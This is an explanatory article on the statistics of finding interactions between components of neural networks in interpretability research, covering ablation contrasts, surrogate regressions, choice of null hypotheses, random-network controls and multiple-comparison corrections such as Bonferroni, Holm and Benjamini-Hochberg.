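# Choosing which feature interactions to believe when explaining a neural network: multiple comparisons, stepwise selection and model averaging

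## What an interaction between two parts of a network is and how it is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. In a typical experiment, researchers switch off one part and record how the output changes. Switching off two parts together often changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, which researchers call an interaction. A list with one importance score per part cannot show interactions, so researchers have to look for them separately.

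That search raises two statistical problems, both familiar from ordinary regression. The first is multiple comparisons. A network with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and when that many are searched, some will stand out by chance. The second is model selection, because several different short lists of interacting pairs may describe the same measurements about equally well. Statisticians' remedies include requiring stronger evidence when there are many tests, using rules to add and drop terms step by step, and averaging over many models instead of choosing one. Whether these remedies work for neural networks depends first on what a researcher measures as an interaction.

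### Components and how to remove them

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running sum, which later layers take as input. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

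A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher can switch off or alter, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. SAE features are an alternative to single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things and so are awkward units for an explanation. An SAE is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations, the numbers inside the model at some layer, as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and most features are inactive on any given input. A feature with activation z and direction d contributes the vector z·d to the sum. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, remove a feature by subtracting that vector and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

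The researcher chooses the components, and that choice can determine whether an interaction exists at all. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. One program detected the letter A followed by the letter B, and its computation was kept the same while the choice of components varied. When the components included the compiler's own variable for "A followed by B", their effects added up exactly. When they included only the variables for the previous letter and the current letter, an additive model explained about half of the variance in the detector, and the product of the two variables explained the rest.

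Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity. In activation patching, a related operation, the researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for instance with the names changed, and copies a component's activity from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction matters. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run shows whether the component was necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activity into the corrupted run shows whether it was sufficient to restore it. Patching is not a substitute for setting a component to zero. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares the two operations on the same components and finds clearly different effect sizes in all five cases it examines.

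### The four-run contrast

Let Y be a single number that summarises the output. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The main effect of a component is the amount by which Y falls when the researcher removes that component alone. The pairwise interaction of components i and j takes four runs of the network:

I(i, j) = Y(neither removed) − Y(i removed) − Y(j removed) + Y(both removed)

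The same four numbers can be regrouped as the effect of removing i while j is present, minus the effect of removing i when j is absent. The contrast is zero if removing i has the same effect whether or not j is present. A constant added to all four numbers cancels out.

Redundancy makes the contrast negative. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an example from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The prompt states that an event lasted from one year to another and leaves the last two digits for the model to complete, and Y measures how strongly the model prefers digits that put the end after the beginning. Removing two of the early MLPs gave these results, with the intact network set to zero:

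| Removed | Y |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| MLP1 | −0.374 |
| MLP2 | −0.517 |
| Both | −1.107 |

The contrast is 0 + 0.374 + 0.517 − 1.107 = −0.216. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If two components were perfectly redundant, the output might be 1 when either or both are present and 0 when both are removed. The contrast would then be −1, although removing either component alone would have no effect.

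Synergy is the opposite case. Suppose the output needs both components, as a detector of "A followed by B" needs both letters:

| Removed | Y |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| i | 0 |
| j | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

The contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. Each component has a main effect of 1, so the main effects add up to 2, although the whole output is only 1.

With additive components the second removal costs the same whether or not the first has taken place:

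| Removed | Y |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| i | 3 |
| j | 4 |
| Both | 2 |

Here the contrast is 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the two main effects, 2 and 1, account for the whole difference between 5 and 2.

Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers need to check them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order from the one used here and report the interaction between the two MLPs as +0.216. Erramilli and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also use the opposite order.

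Calling an interaction "redundancy" or "synergy" also assumes that both components help. The indirect object identification task shows what happens when one does not. A typical prompt mentions Alice and Bob going to a shop and stops just before naming the person Alice hands a book to, so the right next word is "Bob". In GPT-2 small, some attention heads, the name movers, push the output towards "Bob", and others, the negative name movers, suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy. Erramilli found that removing the main name movers lowered Bob's lead over Alice by 0.304 logits, removing the negative ones raised it by 2.270, and removing both raised it by only 0.136. The contrast is −1.830, which has the sign of redundancy, but the two groups do not back each other up. The negative heads have little left to suppress once the name movers are gone.

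### What the value depends on

The first thing that can change an interaction is the scale of the output. Take a choice between two words, with components whose effects add exactly in logits:

| Removed | Logit difference | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.982 |
| i | 2 | 0.881 |
| j | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |
| Contrast | 0 | −0.280 |

The pair looks redundant on the probability scale only because probability flattens out near 1. If the intact network instead had a logit difference of 0, and removing either part alone took it to −2 and removing both took it to −4, the probability contrast would be +0.280 and the same pair would look synergistic. The measured effect of a single part also depends on the scale. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs while GPT-2 XL recalled facts. Their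 ratio for comparing the effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using at least one measure that is roughly linear in logits, reasoning that most patching effects add up on that scale. That is a good default for explaining the computation. The probability figure is still useful to someone who wants to know how often the model will produce a word, but an interaction has no definite meaning unless its scale is stated.

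The result also depends on what replaces the component's activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the main options. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary because there is no reason zero should be a neutral state for the network. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on some other input. Researchers have also added random noise to the input, or used the constant that harms the model's performance least.

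These options remove different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. If all the reference prompts share one sentence pattern, ablating a component in either way leaves its contribution to handling that pattern in place. McGrath and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation inserts many real ones and averages their effects. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network.

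Published interaction estimates vary with the ablation method. For the name movers and negative name movers, Erramilli's contrast changed modestly, from −1.830 with mean ablation to −1.681 with zero ablation. The main effects were less stable. Mean ablation of the main name movers lowered Bob's lead by 0.304 logits, but the zero-ablation averages imply that removing them raised it by about 0.115. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' work on early MLPs, the contrast between MLP2 and MLP3 had a magnitude of 0.134 under mean ablation and 0.087 under resample ablation.

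This sensitivity has a mathematical explanation. For two SAE features at the same layer and token, let δᵢ and δⱼ be the changes that removing them makes to the activation. If the rest of the network computes a smooth function of that activation, the four-run contrast equals δᵢᵀ H δⱼ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this identity for one component and everything that bypasses it, and the same argument applies to two features. An interaction therefore requires curvature, and every contrast is zero if the remaining layers act as a linear function plus a constant over the tested range. The interaction also grows with the size of the changes. With constant curvature, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, but cuts the linear part of each main effect only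 to half. Consistent with this, when Ma and colleagues halved the contribution they removed for each feature, additive predictions left less of the behaviour unexplained in eight of nine settings.

The contrast also depends on which other components are present. Suppose any one of three components can produce the output alone. If the third is switched on throughout, the four runs for the first two give 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the contrast is 0. If the third is switched off throughout, the runs give 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the contrast is −1. The set of other components left switched on is called the background, and a pair has one contrast for each possible background.

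Transformers contain such arrangements. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can cause any test that leaves most of the network intact to miss an interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one backup head had an interaction of size 0.008 with the strongest name mover, within the margin of error of zero, but an interaction of 0.596 with the three name movers as a group. Some of that gap may come from the backup head's pairwise interactions with the other two name movers, which the group figure does not separate out.

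### The surrogate fit

Running the network four times gives the contrast of one pair of components on one background. To examine many pairs on many backgrounds, researchers switch random subsets of components on and off, record the output each time, and fit a regression to the results. This regression is a surrogate fit, a simple formula that approximates the network over the tested range.

The experiment of Ma and colleagues serves as a running example. For each prompt, they take the 16 SAE features with the largest activations at one layer and token position. They choose these features before measuring any feature's effect on the output, so the candidate pool is fixed in advance at 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. The 16 features allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 on/off patterns. They draw 384 of these patterns at random, use 256 for fitting and keep 128 to test the predictions.

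Write xᵢ = +1 when feature i is on and xᵢ = −1 when it is off. The surrogate fit is then

Y ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢ xᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

with one constant, 16 main-effect terms and 120 pair terms, 137 coefficients in all. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors over the 256 patterns as small as possible. In these experiments the main effects alone already predict most of the variation in output, and the pair terms have to account for part of a small remainder.

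Each feature in a pattern has to be on with probability one half, independently of the others. Each xᵢ then averages zero, and so does each pair term xᵢxⱼ, because the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages. The product of any two different terms also averages zero. Multiplying xᵢxⱼ by the main-effect term xᵢ gives xᵢ²xⱼ, which equals xⱼ because xᵢ² is always 1. Two pair terms that share a feature, xᵢxⱼ and xᵢxₖ, multiply to xⱼxₖ, and two that share none multiply to a product of four different features. All the terms are therefore uncorrelated, and over a very large number of patterns the estimate for one pair does not depend on which other pairs are in the regression.

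If an experimenter departed from this design by always switching features j and k together, xᵢxⱼ and xᵢxₖ would be the same column of numbers, and the experimenter could not tell from any regression which of the two pairs mattered. Coding the features as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 is less harmful. The complete fit makes identical predictions, but each pair term has a correlation of 0.58 with the main-effect terms of its own two features, so dropping one term changes the estimated coefficients of the others.

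The pair coefficient βᵢⱼ, fitted to unlimited data, is one quarter of the four-run contrast averaged over all backgrounds. This is because it equals the average of Y·xᵢxⱼ over all patterns, where runs with both features on or both off get a plus sign, runs with only one on get a minus sign, and each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. For the three interchangeable components above, the contrast is 0 on one background and −1 on the other, so the average is −½ and the coefficient is −⅛. Positive and negative contrasts on different backgrounds can cancel in this average, so a pair with a coefficient near zero may still interact strongly in the intact network. A pair with a large coefficient may also show no interaction in a four-run test on the intact network.

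With 256 patterns, the terms are only approximately uncorrelated. Two columns of 256 random signs typically have a correlation of about ±1/16, and among so many columns, some pairs will be much more strongly correlated. Erramilli warns that a real pair and a false one can look alike on the patterns used for fitting, and recommends testing on different ones. The running example also has only 256 observations for 137 coefficients. When Ma and colleagues fitted to 256 patterns, adding pair terms improved the ranking of unseen patterns in all 18 of their combinations of model and task, but with 160 patterns it did so in only 9. The result at 256 is evidence that the pair terms are useful together, but it doesn't show which of the 120 are real.

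### Networks, surrogate fits and circuits

Researchers use the word "fit" for several things. One is a trained network, which is fitted to its training data. Training it again from a different random start gives another network, which may have different interactions. Measurements of the same pair can therefore differ between the two networks and both be right.

A surrogate fit describes one trained network using the 256 recorded outputs, and fitting it does not change the network. Two surrogate fits to the same recordings can contain different pair terms and predict almost equally well. But once the researcher has chosen the output scale, the replacement activity and the distribution of backgrounds, each pair in the network has only one average contrast. Any disagreement between the two fits therefore comes from limited data or from the method of choosing terms.

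A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim performs a task. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit, and they may say that it "fits" when little is lost. But a circuit is only a list of components without coefficients, so it doesn't show whether two heads' effects add, overlap or depend on each other.

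## What it means for a reported interaction to be false

A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, which here is a precise statement of "no real interaction". A reported pair is false if the null hypothesis holds for that pair. Researchers can choose among at least six null hypotheses. The same pair can be false under one and real under another, so the number of false interactions in a list depends on which null hypothesis is chosen.

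Single features raise the same problem. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. Changing it may not affect a model's prediction, it may carry no information about the true outcome, or intervening on it in the world may have no effect. A feature can be irrelevant under one definition but not another, and the researchers advise against comparing two methods unless both target the same null. That advice also applies to interactions.

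| Null hypothesis | The interaction is false if | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zero | the contrast is zero | the prompts, or the on/off patterns |
| Minimum effect | the contrast is no larger than a stated size | the prompts, or the on/off patterns |
| Random network | the contrast is no larger than in networks with random weights or shuffled labels | the weights or the shuffling |
| New prompts | it does not recur on new prompts | the prompts |
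| Retraining | it does not recur in a second network or SAE | the training seed |
| Data-generating process | the process behind the training data has no such interaction | the sample of training data |

### Exactly zero

Almost no pair in a trained network has a contrast of exactly zero. A network is deterministic, so apart from rounding, the four runs on a given prompt always return the same four numbers, and the contrast for that prompt is known without a test. It is exactly zero if one of the two components is inactive on the prompt, because removing that component changes nothing. But transformers apply curved functions such as softmax in every layer, so when both components are active, the contrast is zero only if positive and negative curvature cancel perfectly.

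Averaging over prompts changes the null to "the mean contrast is zero", which is hardly more plausible. Suppose that a pair has a mean contrast of 0.001 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With n prompts, the expected t-statistic is

0.001 / (0.05/√n) = 0.02√n

The test statistic is 0.2 with 100 prompts. It passes 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, at about 9,600 prompts and reaches 4 at 40,000. Prompts are easy to generate, so a researcher can make nearly every pair significant by using enough of them. Yet an interaction of 0.001 logits changes the odds between two words by only a tenth of a percent.

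The same conclusion follows more directly for on/off patterns. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, for example, a researcher could run every possible pattern for a prompt. The pair coefficients would then have no sampling error, and every nonzero coefficient would be "real".

### Too small to matter

A minimum-effect null avoids this by setting in advance a margin ε that an interaction must exceed to count as real, so the null hypothesis is |I| ≤ ε. The pair with a mean contrast of 0.001 logits has a real interaction under the exact-zero null but a false one under a minimum-effect null with ε = 0.05, and adding prompts only makes the second conclusion more certain.

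Testing against a margin is stricter than testing against zero and then discarding small estimates. For example, if the margin is 0.05 logits, an estimate of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02 passes the two-step procedure, because it is three standard errors from zero and larger than the margin. But it is only half a standard error above the margin, which is weak evidence that the true value exceeds 0.05.

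*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) shows how much a margin can matter, although it tests joint effects rather than interactions. In small networks that sort points in the plane into four quadrants, Bleher suppresses a group of neurons by moving the input until they switch off, then tests whether another neuron's activation changes by more than a margin. Each positive result is a directed simplex, an ordered list of the suppressed neurons followed by the one that responded. For each set of inputs, these simplices and the single neurons form a directed simplicial complex.

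Using 512 inputs, Bleher found the same simplices in two networks with hand-written weights at every margin from 0.001 to 0.2 standard deviations of the responding neuron's activation. These complexes had 6 to 16 simplices, not counting single neurons. With a margin of zero they had 28 to 90, and two of the eight complexes were still growing as the number of inputs rose from 256 to 512. Part of the difference arises because, at a margin of zero, the test ignores inputs that produce no change at all.

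Interaction detectors can also pick up tiny effects. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) describes LENS, which selects pairs of input variables and requires each pair's interaction to have a minimum strength. On simulated data without any interactions, the false pairs that passed its other criteria accounted for a median of 0.16% of the spread in a neural network's predictions.

The margin is a judgement about what matters, so statistical methods cannot determine it. It also needs a stated scale, such as logits. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the estimates can make any favoured pair pass.

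### Dead salmons and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Analysis methods that were standard at the time found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for their number, to show that this can produce false findings.

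*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the analogy to neural networks. A "dead salmon" here is an explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper's simplest example is BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. Some summaries of its activations on 300 film-review sentences correlated with whether the sentence was positive (p < 0.05). A simple classifier trained on the activations, called a probe, also predicted sentiment with some success.

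The paper does not expect the correlations to survive a correction for the number of tests. Its harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. To find them, the paper compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised copies:

- For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies.
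- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.
- For the latitude and longitude of place names, the final layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, were about 25 standard deviations above copies that kept the trained input vectors and had random layers after them.

Much of the grammatical information is already in the input token vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so the other layers may contain it despite the results for parts of speech. A comparison with random guessing makes it look as if the network computed this information.

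The proposed remedy begins with a test. The researcher runs the whole method on B randomised networks, counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculates

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100. Instead of randomising the whole network, the researcher can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at one layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy. These controls remove different things, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting which one was used. It also recommends stating exactly what the explanation is meant to predict, how badly it fits and how uncertain it is. When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

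All three experiments concern probes, so they do not show how often random networks produce convincing interactions. Random networks probably produce some, because a network can have curvature without training. Suppose a pair of attention heads in a trained network has a contrast of 0.3 logits, and the heads in the same positions often reach 0.5 in random networks. The pair is real under a minimum-effect null with ε = 0.05 but false under the random-network null. Conversely, if random networks barely change their output when they lose a component, a trained contrast of 0.002 logits might exceed all of theirs and still be negligible.

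The test is harder to apply to pairs of SAE features than to pairs of heads. A random network has a head in every position but no counterpart to a particular SAE feature, so the researcher has to train a new SAE on it and compare distributions of contrasts. The label-shuffled version of the test can use a network trained on shuffled labels. Such a network has large, organised weights, but its training data contained no true relation between inputs and labels.

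### Trained and untrained complexes

Bleher compared complexes from trained and untrained networks, using two network designs. One has two hidden layers of four neurons each, and the other has a hidden layer of three neurons followed by one of four. For each design, Bleher used one trained network and three with random weights, and built a complex for each quadrant from the same inputs in all four networks. The untrained networks classified about a quarter of points correctly, which is chance level.

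For the design with four neurons in each layer, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant. The sizes below include the eight single neurons:

| Quadrant | Trained | Untrained, seed 0 | Untrained, seed 1 | Untrained, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 220 | 370 | 419 | 8 |
| 3 | 132 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| 4 | 38 | 10 | 27 | 58 |

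In the other design, all twelve untrained complexes were smaller than the trained ones, although the largest had 327 simplices against 346.

Bleher concludes that the size of a complex does not show that a network learned its structure. This is well supported, since a network that cannot do the task produced 419 simplices and the trained one produced 220. But this does not show that the trained network's simplices are meaningless. The comparison covers only size, because the neurons in one network do not correspond to those in the other, and a complex that describes an orderly computation could be the same size as one that describes an accidental computation.

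Three random networks are also too few for a test, because by the formula above the p-value for any one quadrant cannot be lower than 1/4, even if all three untrained complexes are smaller. The second design therefore provides little evidence that training enlarges complexes. The twelve comparisons are not independent either, since each untrained network supplies four of them.

The results also don't give a rate of false interactions. Bleher's test checks whether suppressing a group has an effect, but doesn't compare that effect with the effects of the group's members. A simplex with two suppressed neurons can therefore appear even if their effects simply add and the four-run contrast is zero.

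### Objections to random-network nulls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers several objections to its programme. One is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Other researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm, which they want to recover. The paper replies that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption is reasonable for a search through thousands of feature pairs, provided nobody presents the output as findings.

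A more basic objection is that the random-network null tests whether an interaction came from training. If removing two heads together reduces the trained model's output by 0.3 logits more than expected from their separate effects, that remains true however many random networks show the same interaction. The comparison with random networks therefore matters for claiming that training built a backup mechanism, but not for predicting the result of an ablation.

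The result can also depend on details of the random control. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a control made of random directions with the same covariance as a model's activations. On one Qwen model, 5% of these directions scored above 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, which left almost no room for a real direction to score higher. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found under different defensible analysis choices and measures how often two analyses lead to different claims. With circuits of all sizes pooled, the claims differed in 73% of comparisons for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones. The discovered circuits looked less stable than chance because large random circuits touched every component and could support only one claim. With size held fixed, the figures were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for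 random ones.

A result can pass a null test without supporting the intended claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests the common practice of naming an SAE feature after the token it is most associated with. The association test rejected all 16 artificial features used as controls. When the researchers removed the features that had passed, only 45% affected predictions of their own token clearly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of matched control features. The association test was therefore informative, but most of the names still lacked support.

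### New prompts, new networks and the data

An interaction can be large on the prompts a researcher used and absent elsewhere. Suppose a pair has a contrast of −2 logits on one prompt with an unusual name and 0 on the other 19. Its mean over the 20 prompts is exactly −0.1, which exceeds a margin of 0.05 in size, so the interaction is real on those prompts. If the unusual name never comes up again, the reported interaction is false under the new-prompts null. Its absence on new prompts from the same source suggests that the original result was an accident of sampling. If it is absent only on prompts from a different source, the claim applies more narrowly.

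An interacting pair can also recur on every new prompt but disappear when someone retrains the network. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that two copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in random seed had different numbers of attention heads carrying the answer. A redundancy between two heads in one copy may therefore have no counterpart in the other. If it has none, it is false under the retraining null, though still real in the first copy.

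Differences between seeds need checking because they can come from the analysis rather than the networks. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained each model with four seeds and measured how much accuracy it lost when a set of directions was removed from its activations. A small Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) that tracked whether a string had an odd number of ones lost on average 0.46 of its above-chance accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.40. On a bracket-counting task, some of the variation between seeds was an artefact of the choice of layer. Several layers tied for the best probe accuracy, and the analysis used different layers for different seeds. The loss was 0.12–0.14 at one of the two layers used and zero at the other.

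Searches for pairs have a similar problem, because the researcher must first decide which components of the two networks correspond. A second SAE trained on the same network may split one feature into two, so that the original pair disappears even though the network has not changed. A pair can therefore fail to recur because its features were not matched correctly.

A reported interaction can also be judged against the process that generated the data. *Beyond Interaction Scores* describes simulations in which XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, learned interactions between proxy pairs that did not interact in that process. These interactions were about a seventh as strong as that of the true pair. They are correct findings about the model, but a scientist using the model to study the world would be wrong to believe them. A network may also fail to learn an interaction that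 is present in the data.

This null hypothesis applies most naturally to input variables. Two attention heads have no counterpart in the process that generates text unless the researcher has established what each head represents. Finding the same interaction across seeds does not remove that requirement, because networks trained on the same dataset can all learn the same accidental pattern.

### What a p-value covers

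A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the null hypothesis were true and one particular source of randomness were at work. It does not account for sources that the experiment held fixed. Suppose a researcher studies one network with n prompts and m on/off patterns per prompt. If the sources vary independently, the variance of the average estimate, taken as an estimate for networks trained in the same way, is

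σ²(seed) + σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(pattern)/(nm)

The seed term does not shrink with more prompts or patterns. Suppose that the three standard deviations are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 logits, that there are 100 prompts with 256 patterns each, and that the estimated contrast is 0.05:

| Claim about | Terms that count | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| This network on these 100 prompts | pattern | 0.006 | 8.0 |
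| This network on prompts of this kind | pattern, prompt | 0.021 | 2.4 |
| Networks trained in this way | pattern, prompt, seed | 0.201 | 0.2 |

The same estimate is overwhelming evidence for a claim about the 100 prompts, moderate evidence for a claim about the network in general, and almost no evidence for a claim about other training runs. Researchers often mistakenly treat the 25,600 runs as independent observations of the network, and so use the first standard error when they should use the second. Generalising a claim about SAE features beyond one SAE requires another term for the SAE's training seed.

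A researcher cannot estimate the seed term without training more than one network. Training more networks takes little compute for the toy models in Bleher's study but a great deal for a large language model, so most claims about large models have to be about one particular network.

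## How the number of candidate pairs changes the evidence each pair needs

A p-value of 0.01 is fair evidence for an interaction if the researcher tested only one pair. If it is the smallest p-value among 120 pairs, it is about what chance would produce. The strength of a result therefore depends on how many pairs the search could have reported.

### Counting the pairs

The first member of a pair can be any of n components and the second any of the remaining n − 1. This counts each pair twice, so the pool contains

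m = n(n − 1)/2

pairs. The table assumes that none of them really interacts, so that 5% of the tests give p < 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/m, and the last column translates it into standard errors from zero, for a two-sided test with normal errors.

| Components | Pairs | False positives expected at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 SAE features | 120 | 6 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 |
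| 144 attention heads | 10,296 | about 515 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
| 32,000 SAE features | about 512 million | about 25.6 million | 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.5 |

Testing even a modest number of candidate pairs makes at least one false positive very likely. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, calculate that 50 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real effects. With 120 tests, the chance is 99.8%. To their knowledge, researchers testing feature importance often ignored this problem at the time.

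The evidence needed per pair grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. To be significant, an estimated interaction must be 1.96 standard errors from zero if it is the only one tested, and 6.5 if it is one of half a billion. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so an interaction that would just reach significance in a single test needs about 5 times as many prompts when testing all pairs of 144 heads, and 11 times as many when testing all pairs of 32,000 features.

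Testing the largest pool is harder than this suggests. Removing each of 512 million pairs on just 100 prompts takes 51 billion runs of the network. A p-value near 10⁻¹⁰ is also reliable only if errors are normal far out in the tails, and a few unusual prompts can violate that assumption.

The number of tests also grows when the researcher measures each pair in several ways. Testing every pair of the 144 heads with three replacement activities and two output scales makes 61,776 tests, and reporting only the most striking combination does not reduce that number.

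### Four corrections

Each standard correction takes the m p-values and returns a list of pairs to report. Below, p₍₁₎ is the smallest p-value and p₍ₘ₎ is the largest.

The Bonferroni correction selects every pair with p ≤ α/m. Each false pair passes with probability at most α/m, and there are at most m false pairs, so the probability that any of them passes is at most α. This controls the family-wise error rate no matter how the tests depend on one another.

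Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer pairs. It compares p₍₁₎ with α/m, p₍₂₎ with α/(m − 1), p₍₃₎ with α/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and reports the pairs before it. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the null hypothesis is true for m₀ pairs. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m₀ p-values remain, so the limit is at most α/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ pairs has a p-value that low is at most α.

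The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. It finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

and reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values, where q is the highest acceptable FDR. A p-value above its own limit still gets in if a larger one meets its limit. The reasoning is that a cutoff of kq/m lets through about m₀kq/m false pairs, which is at most a share q of the k reported.

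That reasoning is only a sketch, because the cutoff depends on the data. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that BH keeps the FDR at or below qm₀/m if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this dependence means that a higher test statistic for a pair with a true null never makes high statistics for the other pairs less likely. If no pair truly interacts, every reported pair is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

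For any other kind of dependence they offer a stricter version, the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure. It runs the same steps with q divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This sum is 5.4 for 120 pairs, 9.8 for 10,296 and 20.6 for 512 million.

A small example from the same paper shows the four procedures on real data. An experiment compared the uterine weights of six groups of mice, each given a different solution, with those of one control group. The table gives the limit for each p-value with α and q at 0.05:

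| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 6 | 0.183 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Reported | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

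With larger pools the gaps widen. Suppose that a search through the 10,296 pairs of heads ends with 30 rejections. The cutoff for the thirtieth pair is then:

| Procedure | Cutoff | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
| Holm | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
| BY | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 |
| BH | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 |

Holm's cutoff is barely higher than Bonferroni's here, because removing 29 of the 10,296 pairs hardly changes the number of tests. The BH cutoff is 30 times the Bonferroni threshold, but BY loses most of that increase and is stricter than Bonferroni when it rejects nine or fewer pairs. The BH and BY cutoffs also depend on the number of rejections, so p-values that give 30 rejections under BH may give fewer under BY, at a lower cutoff.

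Researchers can also change the result by splitting the pool into groups and correcting within each one. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalyse a study of lead exposure in children that measured 35 outcomes in three groups. Controlling the family-wise error rate within each group gave six significant outcomes, while controlling it over all 35 gave two. BH gave nine either way. They note that controlling the FDR within each group also controls it over the whole set, provided the groups are large and do not consist only of true nulls. This does not hold for the family-wise error rate, so a researcher who applies Bonferroni at 0.05 separately in each of 12 layers may have up to a 60% chance of at least one false pair somewhere in the network.

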